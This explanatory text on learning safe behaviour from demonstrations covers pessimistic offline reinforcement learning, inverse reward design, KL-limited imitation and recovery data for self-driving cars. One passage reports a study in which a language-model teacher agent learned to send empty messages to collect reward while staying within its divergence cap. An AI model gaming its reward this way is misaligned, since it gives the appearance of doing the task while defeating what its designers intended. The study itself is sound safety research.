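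Every path on a real hillside carries some chance of a slip, so a planner forbidden to take any chance of falling could never leave the hut. The builder therefore has to allow some risk. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's method to uncertain outcomes and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint.

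A cap on risk still ignores the benefit of taking the risk. The walker leaves the spikes at home on dry mornings and so accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall to save five minutes. If the builder treats this as the largest acceptable extra risk, the planner may use the storm ledge, which adds the same chance of a fall, even if it saves only a second.

A yes-or-no rule also fails when no permitted option is left. Suppose the walker has always gone round both the mine shaft and a neighbour's vegetable garden, and the learner has correctly marked both as forbidden. Then a flood leaves only two ways out of the meadow, across the garden or across the shaft. The learner's list gives no reason to prefer the garden. A builder could rank the two by the longest detour the walker has made to avoid each, but that brings back the numerical penalties that the yes-or-no rule was supposed to replace.

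## Choosing pessimism where there are no data

Precautions put limits on L, and detours can reveal a hidden mine shaft, but some places have no visible effect on anyone's behaviour. A learner that plans ahead still needs a value for those places. The usual default is pessimism, which means choosing a value from the low end of what the data allow.

### Estimate minus penalty

A learner that can practise freely often adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried, because trying them brings information. A learner with a fixed dataset can't try anything, so pessimistic methods subtract a penalty instead, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains.

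Suppose villagers have recorded their walks on several routes, and each walk scores −1 per minute. The builder subtracts 10/√n from the average score of a route with n recorded walks. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so the builder gives untried routes a floor of −1,000.

| Route | Recorded walks | Average score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual path | 400 | −20 | 0.5 | −20.5 |
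| Sheep track | 4 | −17 | 5 | −22 |
| Woodland path | 25 | −21 | 2 | −23 |
| Storm ledge | 0 | none | n/a | −1,000 |
| New footbridge | 0 | none | n/a | −1,000 |

The sheep track has the best average, but its four walks may all have been on dry days. A pessimistic learner subtracts a larger penalty from averages based on fewer walks, so it chooses the usual path. Halving a path's penalty takes four times as many walks.

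In a task with several steps, the calculation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + (expected value of the next state) − Γ(s, a),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and Γ is the penalty. The method starts at the last step and works backwards, so a penalty on an unfamiliar state also lowers the value of familiar actions that lead to it. A well-trodden turning that ends at an unexplored gully would get a low value.

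### What the guarantee covers

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced this method and proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy. For a single decision the proof takes one line. Assume that every estimate is within its penalty of the true value, so a pessimistic score is never above the truth. If the learner picks A, then for any other action B,

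true value of A ≥ pessimistic score of A ≥ pessimistic score of B ≥ true value of B − 2 × (penalty on B).

The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on B. In the table, that is 1 minute compared with the usual path and 10 minutes compared with the sheep track. For longer tasks, this limit depends on the sum of the penalties along the good policy's route, and not on how well the data cover other routes. Without a penalty, coverage of the other routes would matter, because a route with little data can look good by luck and mislead the learner. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a class of linear models, no method can do much better with the same data.

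*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar guarantee in terms of the coverage ratio from the first section. One step of a proof in the paper shows that good actions missing from the data add at most 4SC/(9N) to the expected loss, where S is the number of situations, N is the number of records and C is the largest ratio. For 100 situations, 10,000 records and a largest ratio of 10, this is 0.044.

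On this scale, the largest possible difference between two rewards is 1, so 0.044 can be a large amount. If that difference is a million minutes, 0.044 means 44,000 minutes.

The table has the same weakness. By the 3/N rule used earlier for mistakes, 400 walks without a fall are consistent with a fall probability of up to about 0.75%. The half-minute penalty on the usual path covers that risk only if L is at most about 67. If L is a million, the penalty would have to be 7,500 minutes to cover it.

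*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of the theory, calls penalties based on the full range of outcomes overly pessimistic and favors penalties based on how much outcomes vary. These work well for ordinary delays, but the outcomes of 400 walks without a fall vary very little, so their variance doesn't reveal the risk of a rare disaster. Bounds of this kind usually need a second term for events too rare to have appeared in the data. That term depends on the worst possible outcome, so the penalty again depends on L.

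The guarantees above also assume that the data include rewards, which recordings of people usually lack. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) infers the rewards from people's choices and uses a penalty that covers errors in both the inferred rewards and the physics. The shortfall still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but only if the choices cover what matters. A system can learn almost nothing about the bottom of the cliff from the choices of careful people.

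### Versions for large problems

A car rarely enters exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. In 2020 several groups published alternatives to counting. Conservative Q-learning, by Kumar and colleagues, trains a neural network to estimate Q and adds a term that lowers the estimates for actions the learner tends to choose and raises those for recorded actions. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, learns a model of the physics and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever that model's predictions are uncertain. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated run with a low reward as soon as it leaves the situations the data cover.

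*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, still presents pessimism as the main design principle for learning from fixed data, but notes that a pessimistic learner avoids regions the data cover poorly even when those regions are good.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps a learner close to its data, the reward may matter less than expected. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs reversed, and trained about 16,000 learners.

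One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The table also includes a two-legged walker. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The ATAC algorithm trains a policy against the most unfavourable value estimates that roughly fit the data.

| Task, data and algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
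| Hopper, one policy of medium skill, ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies, ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, one policy of medium skill, conservative Q-learning | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

In the first row, the policy that produced the data scored 44 and stayed up for 457 steps on average. The learner trained with zero reward stayed up for almost the full 1,000.

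Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner avoids leaving the data at any later time. In the hopper data a run ends when the robot falls, so the learner can stay among recorded states for a long time by copying the stretches that kept the robot upright. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it has while staying inside the data's support. If every policy that stays inside the support is good, the reward hardly matters.

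The other two rows show the limits. Data from many policies include many ways to survive, some of them poor, so the learner needs the right reward to choose between them. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, mostly failed on the walker, so a method called pessimistic won't necessarily behave this way.

Two details of the experiment matter for disasters. Before training with wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the recorded falls, because otherwise a learner could stay "inside the data" by falling over. They also chose the strength of the pessimism by running trained policies in the simulator and keeping the setting with the best true score, which a builder with no safe simulator couldn't do. For the first row, the chosen setting was 100 times larger with zero reward than with the reversed reward.

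Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from simulated driving and navigation tasks with safety rules, removed every step that broke a rule, and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. One of these, ATAC, kept its violations within the permitted limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, counting one exactly at the limit. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved driving in a circle, ATAC's violations were about 3 to 6 times the limit.

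The caution in these results comes from the people who filtered or cut short the data and from the designers who chose a pessimistic algorithm. A builder can check how much of it depends on the reward by training a second policy with the reward set to zero. If that policy is just as cautious, the system's safety doesn't come from the reward, and a change in the data could remove the caution.

### Pessimism inside inverse reinforcement learning

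Inverse reinforcement learning often alternates between guessing a reward function and training a policy on it. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows why the training step can be slow. A path that forks 20 times has about a million possible endings, and an expert who always turns left reaches only one of them. If a guessed reward function puts a reward on one of the other endings, an ordinary learner may have to try every ending to find it.

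A learner with pessimistic values gives every right turn the lowest possible value, because the expert never took one. If the worst reward is −1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, that value is −1/(1 − γ) = −100. The learner then goes left without searching. On simulated robot tasks, this approach matched expert performance with much less practice than earlier methods.

Although the aim was speed, one observation also applies to safety. Giving unfamiliar places a low reward isn't enough, because an ordinary learner has to visit a place to discover that its reward is low, and at a cliff edge the visit itself is the disaster. The values the learner uses to choose its actions therefore have to be pessimistic before it takes its first step.

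Even so, Wu and colleagues' method runs each new policy in the environment and adds the results to its data. This helps it recover from small mistakes, but early policies should run in a simulator if a mistake could be fatal.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function has gaps too. Suppose a designer gives a robot −1 for each square of path and −2 for each square of bog, after testing it on a map with only those two terrains. The robot then moves to a hillside with loose scree. If the software gives unknown terrain a reward of 0, the robot will cross three squares of scree rather than go around on eight squares of path.

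Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment by following the stated one),

where β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each candidate true reward. The training map had no scree, so candidates that give it +1, −1 or −50 per square explain the designer's choice equally well.

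The robot then plans for the worst candidate. Crossing the scree could score 3 × (−50) = −150, and the path scores −8, so the robot takes the path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps with lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the easier version, the robot had a sensor reading that identified lava. In the harder one, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indication that lava existed. In both versions, the robot that inferred candidate rewards entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. Both robots did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The inferring robot's problem became harder because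 it had to infer candidate rewards from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

To plan for the worst, the robot uses a limited sample of candidate rewards. It can judge a whole route by the single candidate that rates it lowest, or judge each step by whichever candidate rates that step lowest. The second method was much more reliable, because for each terrain the sample then needs only one candidate that is pessimistic about it, rather than a single candidate that is pessimistic about every terrain.

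The robot also needs a reference point for its scores. If the scale happens to give one action 0 under every candidate, the robot will choose that action unless another scores above 0 under all of them. Scoring the starting position as 0 makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. In the experiments, scoring the average behaviour from training as 0 worked better, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

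*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious planner as one that prefers rewards with low variance across the candidates. Low variance isn't enough, because an action that every candidate scores at −1,000 has zero variance and is still a terrible choice.

Inverse reward design detects that the designer never considered scree, but it can't determine how bad scree is. The −50 came from the range of candidates that somebody chose. If the lowest had been −2, the worst case for the crossing would have been −6, and the robot would have crossed.

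### Staying close to an imitator

Some methods require the policy to stay close to a model of the demonstrator instead of lowering the values of unfamiliar options. Developers of language models often do this when they train a model on a reward, using the original text-predicting model as the reference. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If a policy always takes an action to which the reference gives probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), which is 6.9 when p = 1/1,000 and infinite when p = 0.

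The reference is only a prediction of the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from it may not rule out everything that person never does, as limiting divergence from the actual demonstrator would. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between the prediction and the demonstrator matters most in new situations.

They consider an ideal predictor that keeps every possible model of the demonstrator and gives simpler models more weight. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then pursues the reward whatever the consequences. Recordings made before the event fit both equally well, just as the walker's recordings fitted both cliffs in the first section, so the predictor has to keep some weight on the twin. If describing the switch takes 10 extra bits, the twin keeps about a thousandth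 of the original's weight, and a reward-seeking policy can follow the twin at a divergence of about 6.9.

More recordings barely help. They make known situations more predictable, but simple events that have never happened before keep happening, and the switch could come at any of them. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

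To see whether real systems behave similarly, the researchers trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped its total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 per conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a cap of 10, it did this part of the time. Switching to silence used up much of the allowed divergence at the start, but staying silent afterwards added very little.

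A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's above the trained agent's in 85% of cases for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger. These results support the claim that a policy can stay near an imitator and still be far from any human. They don't show a disaster, and the ideal predictor in the proof can't be built.

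*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual path | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Turn back | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
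| Storm ledge | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to 0.75, and the imitator asks for help the other 25% of the time. If the true demonstrator is among the models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a limit on the distance from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on the distance from the demonstrator.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic system. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns is an obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

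### The price of avoiding harmless things

In the first table, the storm ledge and the new footbridge both score −1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their robot, which avoids lava but would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

For many systems, this caution is reasonable. If the bridge saves 3 minutes a day, refusing it wastes about 18 hours a year, whereas a fatal fall is permanent. This caution is harder to justify when delay does harm, as it would for a robot carrying medicine. A penalty based on features can help, because a new bridge made of the same planks as an old one then counts as partly familiar. But the designer chooses the features, and if the only feature is the width of the walking surface, a crumbling ledge may also look familiar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the better solution.

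### The floor is a guess at L

The problem is harder when the learner knows the physics. Suppose a survey shows that the storm ledge is ordinary ground except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. The learner now gives the floor value only to the bottom of the cliff, instead of the whole ledge. With a floor of −1,000, the risk counts as a loss of about 0.1 minutes, so the learner takes the ledge to save 2 minutes. It would stay off only if the floor were below about −20,000, the same threshold that applied to L.

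Floors derived from everyday rewards can be far too high. The floor of −100 in the forking path assumes that nothing is worse than repeating the worst ordinary step forever. In Li and colleagues' hopper experiments with zero or random rewards, ATAC allowed no value below −200. With either floor, the walker would step onto the ledge.

A builder can choose a floor below every threshold that matters without claiming to know L. Precautions can help with this choice too. The walker's habits showed that L is at least 2,500, assuming ordinary attitudes to risk, so a floor of −1,000 was too high. But an extremely low floor can stop the learner from acting at all. After 400 safe walks, the probability of a fall could still be as high as 0.75%. With a floor of −1,000,000, that is an expected loss of 7,500 minutes, and a learner that plans for it will never leave the hut. The builder therefore has to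 combine the low floor with better evidence that the usual path is safe.

### Reckless data

A pessimistic learner treats whatever is common in the data as safe. Suppose reckless walkers have used a crumbling path 400 times. The path saves one minute but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall on each walk. There is a 67% chance that the recordings contain no falls (0.999^400). If so, the crumbling path has the same half-minute penalty as the usual path and a better average, so the learner picks it.

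Filtering the data can fix this, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, but only if somebody can recognise reckless behaviour that happened to end well. Recorded falls are worth keeping if they carry a realistic penalty, but if the penalty is missing or wrong, they make falling familiar to the learner. More varied data can therefore make a pessimistic learner less safe, even though it gives a learner with the right reward more to learn from.

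### When every option is unfamiliar

If the hut is on fire and the usual path is blocked, only the storm ledge and the footbridge are left. Both have the floor value, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. A little data can make the choice worse. If one daredevil has crossed the ledge in 18 minutes, its score becomes −18 − 10 = −28, and the learner chooses it over the footbridge, which is sound but which nobody has used.

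Refusing to act doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that stays put by default would remain in the burning hut. Cohen and colleagues note that their pessimistic imitator may give every action zero probability, and they would then let it ask a person instead of choosing. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but they are most likely in an emergency, when nobody may have time to answer.

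The builder needs information besides visit counts. If an engineer estimates that the bridge fails once in a million crossings and the ledge once in 10,000, the learner can rank them without knowing L, provided both failures are equally bad. If one option risks a broken leg and the other a death, a single floor for everything unfamiliar can produce the wrong ranking, and the builder has to set a separate floor for each outcome.

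## Adding recovery examples to driving data

A learning system can act pessimistically when data are missing, but its builder can also add data. For a self-driving car, the obvious addition is examples of getting back into the lane after a mistake.

### How rare crashes are

American drivers covered 3,294 billion miles in 2024. Police reported 6.18 million crashes that year, of which about 1.68 million caused injuries but no deaths and 36,297 were fatal, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency. Many crashes involve several vehicles, so one driver's chance of being in a crash is higher than these totals suggest. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists the number of vehicles involved and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Dividing the miles driven by those numbers gives the average distance one vehicle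 covers per crash.

| Type of crash | Vehicles involved in 2024 | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any, including unreported | 23.3 million | 141,000 |
| Police-reported | 10.9 million | 301,000 |
| Injury | 3.07 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal | 55,620 | 59 million |

Deaths have become rarer since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) reports 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and about 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate at 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

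Even a large driving dataset is likely to contain few or no crashes. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving program for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving by experts, with no collisions. If the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, they covered 36,000 miles. At the national rates, we would expect about 0.12 police-reported crashes in a log of that length, and one fatal crash in about 1,600 such logs. Expert drivers probably crash less than average, because the national figures include drunk and reckless drivers. Crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for 30% of traffic deaths in 2024.

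Such a log also lacks the seconds before a crash, when a car is drifting towards the kerb or closing too fast on the car ahead. Those seconds would show how a driver recovers, which a program needs to learn so that it can correct its own mistakes.

### Why small errors grow

A series of small errors could take the cloned walker in the first section over the edge, because each error moved it further from the recorded states. A driving program makes so many decisions that even rare errors matter.

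*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a program that makes 20 decisions a second, or T = 1,200 a minute. If a program like this has a chance ε = 1/10,000 of making a wrong decision in a familiar situation, it makes εT = 0.12 initial errors a minute on average. The total number of wrong decisions depends on how long the program takes to recover from these errors.

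| Length of drive | Recovers at once | Recovers after 2 seconds | Never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.12 | 4.8 | 72 |
| 2 minutes | 0.24 | 9.6 | 288 |

The last column assumes that every decision after the first error is wrong. On average, the first error comes about halfway through the drive, when half the decisions remain, so the expected number of wrong decisions is about εT × T/2. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this number in the first two columns but quadruples it in the last.

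In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that the total loss from plain copying exceeds the expert's by, at worst, an amount proportional to εT². If the learner always recovers within 2 seconds, its loss grows only in proportion to T, which is why examples of recovery are valuable.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, gets the slower growth by collecting data in the learner's own situations. The learner drives, an expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Then the process repeats. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, write the limit on the extra cost as

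T·ε_min + T·ε_regret + (a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows).

Here ε_min is the average error of the single policy that does best on all the collected data, and ε_regret is how much worse the successive policies did than that one. With a suitable training method, ε_regret also shrinks towards zero, leaving only T·ε_min. ε_min differs from ε because it includes errors in the awkward situations that the learner got itself into. If ε_min is 1 in 1,000, ten times the ε in the example, the total error is 1.2 per minute, which is still far less than 72.

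The disadvantage is that a half-trained program has to drive. Li, Wolinski and Lin point out that for a car, each round corresponds to an accident. They try to learn more from each accident by using a second simulator to return to the moments before a simulated crash and find many ways to avoid it.

Their later theorem keeps the linear growth in T and also gives the number of examples needed. Apart from a constant factor, this is T² × l_max² × ln(1/μ), where l_max is the largest possible loss from one decision and μ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a one-minute drive with l_max = 1 and μ = 5%, this is about 4.3 million examples. But the theorem requires the training loss to be at least as large as the true cost. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, l_max must be at least 1,000, and the number rises to at least 4.3 trillion. So a builder can't apply even this improved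 guarantee to disasters without deciding how bad they are.

A low error rate can also be misleading. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. A program that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in 1,198 of the 1,200 decisions made each minute, missing only the start and end of the braking. If it drove alone, it would never brake. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure in programs that can infer their own previous actions from a series of images. When a pedestrian steps out, such a program tends to brake late or not at all, even though its errors on training and validation data are low.

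### Early recovery examples

Dean Pomerleau faced this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle along a road. *ADAPS* quotes him as writing that the network "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving" but also how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. To produce such examples without swerving a real vehicle, he shifted recorded camera images so that the vehicle appeared off-centre, and paired each shifted image with steering that would bring the vehicle back.

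NVIDIA's 2016 system, PilotNet, had a camera on each side of the central one. The left camera recorded roughly what the central camera would have recorded if the car were too far left. Li, Wolinski and Lin used the same arrangement for the lane-following part of their program, with three cameras behind the windscreen. They kept the driver's steering angle for the central image and adjusted it for the other two. Once trained, the program needed only the central camera.

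The adjustment can be calculated with geometry. If a car is half a metre too far left and should be back on the centre line 20 metres ahead, it has to aim about 1.4 degrees to the right of the lane's direction. If it should be back within 10 metres, the angle is about 2.9 degrees. The driver never made this correction, so the designer can't tell from the recordings how urgent it was. The designer has to choose the distance, which determines how hard the car steers away from the edge.

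### ChauffeurNet

Bansal and colleagues could alter recordings more freely because their program works from a drawn picture of the road from above instead of directly from camera images. Separate software makes this picture from the sensor data and draws other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes. Moving a box is much easier than faking a realistic camera image from a new position. The program predicts where its own car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds, and a controller turns this path into steering and acceleration.

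They made each recovery example as follows:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end.
2. Move the car's position at the midpoint by a random amount, up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and turn its heading by up to π/3 (60 degrees) either way.
3. Fit a smooth path from the start through the new midpoint to the end.
4. Discard paths that bend too sharply for a car.

Each altered example has a tenth of the weight of a real one in training. The weight is low because a program trained heavily on altered paths might learn to wander out of its lane, since each of these paths shows the car leaving the lane as well as returning to it.

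The program also receives the car's past positions as input, which creates the copycat problem again. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples.

To see what each part contributed, they trained five versions and ran them in simulation, with 20 variations of each test. All five did well on simple tasks such as following a lane or stopping at a red light. Their results differed in harder situations, such as starting off-centre on the approach to a bend or passing a parked car.

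| Version | Training | Recovered from an off-centre start | Hit the parked car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M0 | copying only | never | about half the time |
| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | at lower speeds (half the tests) | about half the time |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties, including for collisions and leaving the road | at lower speeds (half the tests) | about half the time |
| M3 | M2 with half the weight on copying | always | about half the time |
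| M4 | M2 with copying switched off for a random half of the examples | always | 10% |

M0 and M1 differ only in the altered paths, so comparing them isolates the effect of those paths. Adding the paths raised the recovery rate from zero to one half. It made little difference to how often the model hit the parked car, although M0 also sometimes got stuck behind it.

The last row is more encouraging, but the cause of the improvement is harder to identify. M4 combines altered paths, penalties and less copying, and no version had the penalties without the altered paths. The test was also small, and two collisions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, if we treat the runs as a random sample. But some of the runs started so fast that even a perfect driver might have hit the parked car.

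In a third test, the program came up behind a slower car. Some versions stopped and stayed there. M3 did better than M4 in the most difficult runs. In two of them, M4 tried to pass the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road. Changes that help a program get past a parked car can evidently make it drive too aggressively elsewhere.

A builder who chose the version that copied the expert most accurately would have chosen wrongly. On 10,000 recorded examples of expert driving, M0's predictions were closer to the expert's path than M4's, even though M4 drove much better. To find out whether a program can recover, a builder has to let it act on its own decisions, at least in simulation.

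### Coming back without knowing what to fear

Recovery examples show a learning system what to do near a disaster, but not how bad the disaster would be. Thousands of examples of stepping back from a cliff edge would fit a survivable drop onto sand as well as a fatal one.

The best recovery sometimes depends on the size of the catastrophic loss, L. Suppose a walker too close to the edge can go straight back inland, which loses a minute, or curve back gradually, which loses no time but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall. The gradual return is better only if L, measured in minutes, is below 1,000. A program that fits smooth curves will produce the gradual return every time, without anyone having considered L.

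The danger is greater if the builder then uses the altered paths to infer a reward. An inverse reinforcement learning method that takes the gradual return for a person's choice will conclude that L is at most 1,000, because the walker apparently refused to spend a minute on removing a 1 in 1,000 risk. No walker made that choice. Real recoveries are different, because a person who brakes hard or loses time to get back is showing some concern about the danger. (A safety driver taking over the wheel may give the same kind of evidence.)

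Altered paths can also mislead pessimistic learners. If a builder adds 400 artificial walks that approach the edge and return, the previous section's 10/√n penalty falls to half a minute near the edge, the same as on the usual path. The learner then treats the edge as familiar, although nobody has gathered evidence that walking there is safe. Builders should label artificial examples and leave them out of both reward inference and visit counts, even if they use them to train the policy's actions.

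ChauffeurNet's altered paths also include bad behaviour. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept paths that ran into other vehicles or left the road, so that they could train the model with penalties for these outcomes. M1 had no such penalties and was trained to copy those paths along with the good ones. In later versions, penalties set by the designers marked collisions and leaving the road as undesirable.

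### Recovery without recovery examples

Kieto's September 2026 study raises the possibility that a program can learn from much less data how to recover. The study trained a small neural network simply to copy about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The network receives camera images, laser measurements, the car's speed and acceleration, and points along the centre of the lane.

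The 448 recordings were mostly 30 seconds long. Each began with the car offset by up to 0.25 metres sideways and 3 degrees in heading. Kieto added these offsets to vary the routes, not to teach recovery, but the autopilot had to correct them, so the recordings contain some small recoveries. Recordings made to teach recovery came a week after the tested version of the network and were not used to train it.

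In Kieto's runs, the network drove for hours without a collision or human help, including on routes it had not trained on. It sometimes left its lane or even the road, then steered back. Kieto calls this a qualitative observation and doesn't claim that the network recovers reliably. The runs had no fixed set of routes and no log of how often it left the road, how far it went or how often it failed to return.

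The study proposes a way to measure recovery. A tester would start the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing up to 30 degrees away from the lane's direction. The largest offsets are 12 times the sideways displacement and 10 times the change in heading in the training data. The car would pass if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it came within half a metre of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stayed there for a second. Nobody has run this test yet, so the factor of 12 describes its planned range, not a measured recovery.

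A network trained on small recoveries could plausibly make large ones, because the lane points make the problem easier. They come from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. A lane point 10 metres ahead is about 1.4 degrees to one side when the car is 0.25 metres off-centre, and about 17 degrees when it is 3 metres off-centre. A network that has learned to steer towards the points could use the same rule in both cases. Kieto also found that markers showing the route were visible in the camera images, which gave the network another cue. A real car with a less accurate position estimate might not recover so well.

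Kieto suggests training one network with no starting offsets, one with the present small offsets and one with explicit recovery routes, then comparing how far off-centre each can start and still return. Removing the lane points in a separate test would show how much the network relies on them. If the small offsets were enough, a builder could avoid constructing many of the artificial paths that ChauffeurNet needed.

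The network would still have learned nothing about how bad a crash is. The roads had no other traffic or pedestrians, the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs, and only 2% of the training data involved braking. Steering towards the lane centre works well on an empty road, but it gives the network no reason to wait if a cyclist is in the way.

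## Simulating crashes and setting their cost

Recovery examples teach a program to steer back into its lane, but not how much delay it should accept to avoid a crash. In a simulator, a program can crash thousands of times and learn from each crash. The simulator's physics determines when two vehicles touch and how fast they are moving, but someone still has to specify how heavily to penalize the crash.

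### Penalties for overlap

Bansal and colleagues wrote such costs into ChauffeurNet, the program they trained on altered recordings. For each future moment, the program predicts which squares of ground its car will occupy, on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. The collision loss is the average over the whole grid of

(probability that the car occupies the square) × (1 if another road user is there, otherwise 0).

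A second loss likewise penalises overlap with squares that aren't road. The recordings contain no collisions, so once a program copies them well, there is no overlap left to penalise. Some of the altered paths run into other vehicles, which keeps the penalties active throughout training.

These formulas set a relative cost for each kind of crash, whether or not anyone intended it. A parked car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 250 squares, while a pedestrian in a box 60 centimetres wide covers 9. The penalty for complete overlap with the car is therefore about 28 times the penalty for complete overlap with the pedestrian, regardless of speed.

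The penalties can also conflict with copying. If an altered path hits a parked car, the copying loss rewards following that path while the collision loss penalises it. *Imitation dropout* switches off the copying loss for a random half of the training examples, so only the other losses train the model on those examples. One of these still ties the car to the shape of the path, though not to the speed along it. Halving the weight on copying instead leaves the conflict in every example, which may be why dropout did much better in the parked-car test.

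### Practice with a simple penalty

ChauffeurNet is penalised for predicted overlaps, but it doesn't drive during training. In reinforcement learning it would, and each choice would affect what happened next. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this kind of practice with copying. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their program drives a simulated car through a segment while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. It maximises

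(expected total reward) + λ × (average log-probability of the expert's actions),

where λ sets the weight on copying. The reward consists of two penalties at each time step:

- The collision penalty starts when another vehicle is 1 metre away and grows to 1 on contact.
- The off-road penalty starts 1 metre inside the road edge, reaches 1 at the edge and stops growing at 2, a metre beyond it.

With equal weights, the penalty per step for driving a metre off the road is twice the penalty for hitting another vehicle, however hard the impact. The program also discounts later rewards by 8% per step. If a step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a crash 2 seconds away counts for about 8% of its stated penalty.

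To find dangerous segments, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples. It predicts whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if a different planner drove the car. The table compares programs trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

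| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, full test set | Progress, full test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain copying | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Copying with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
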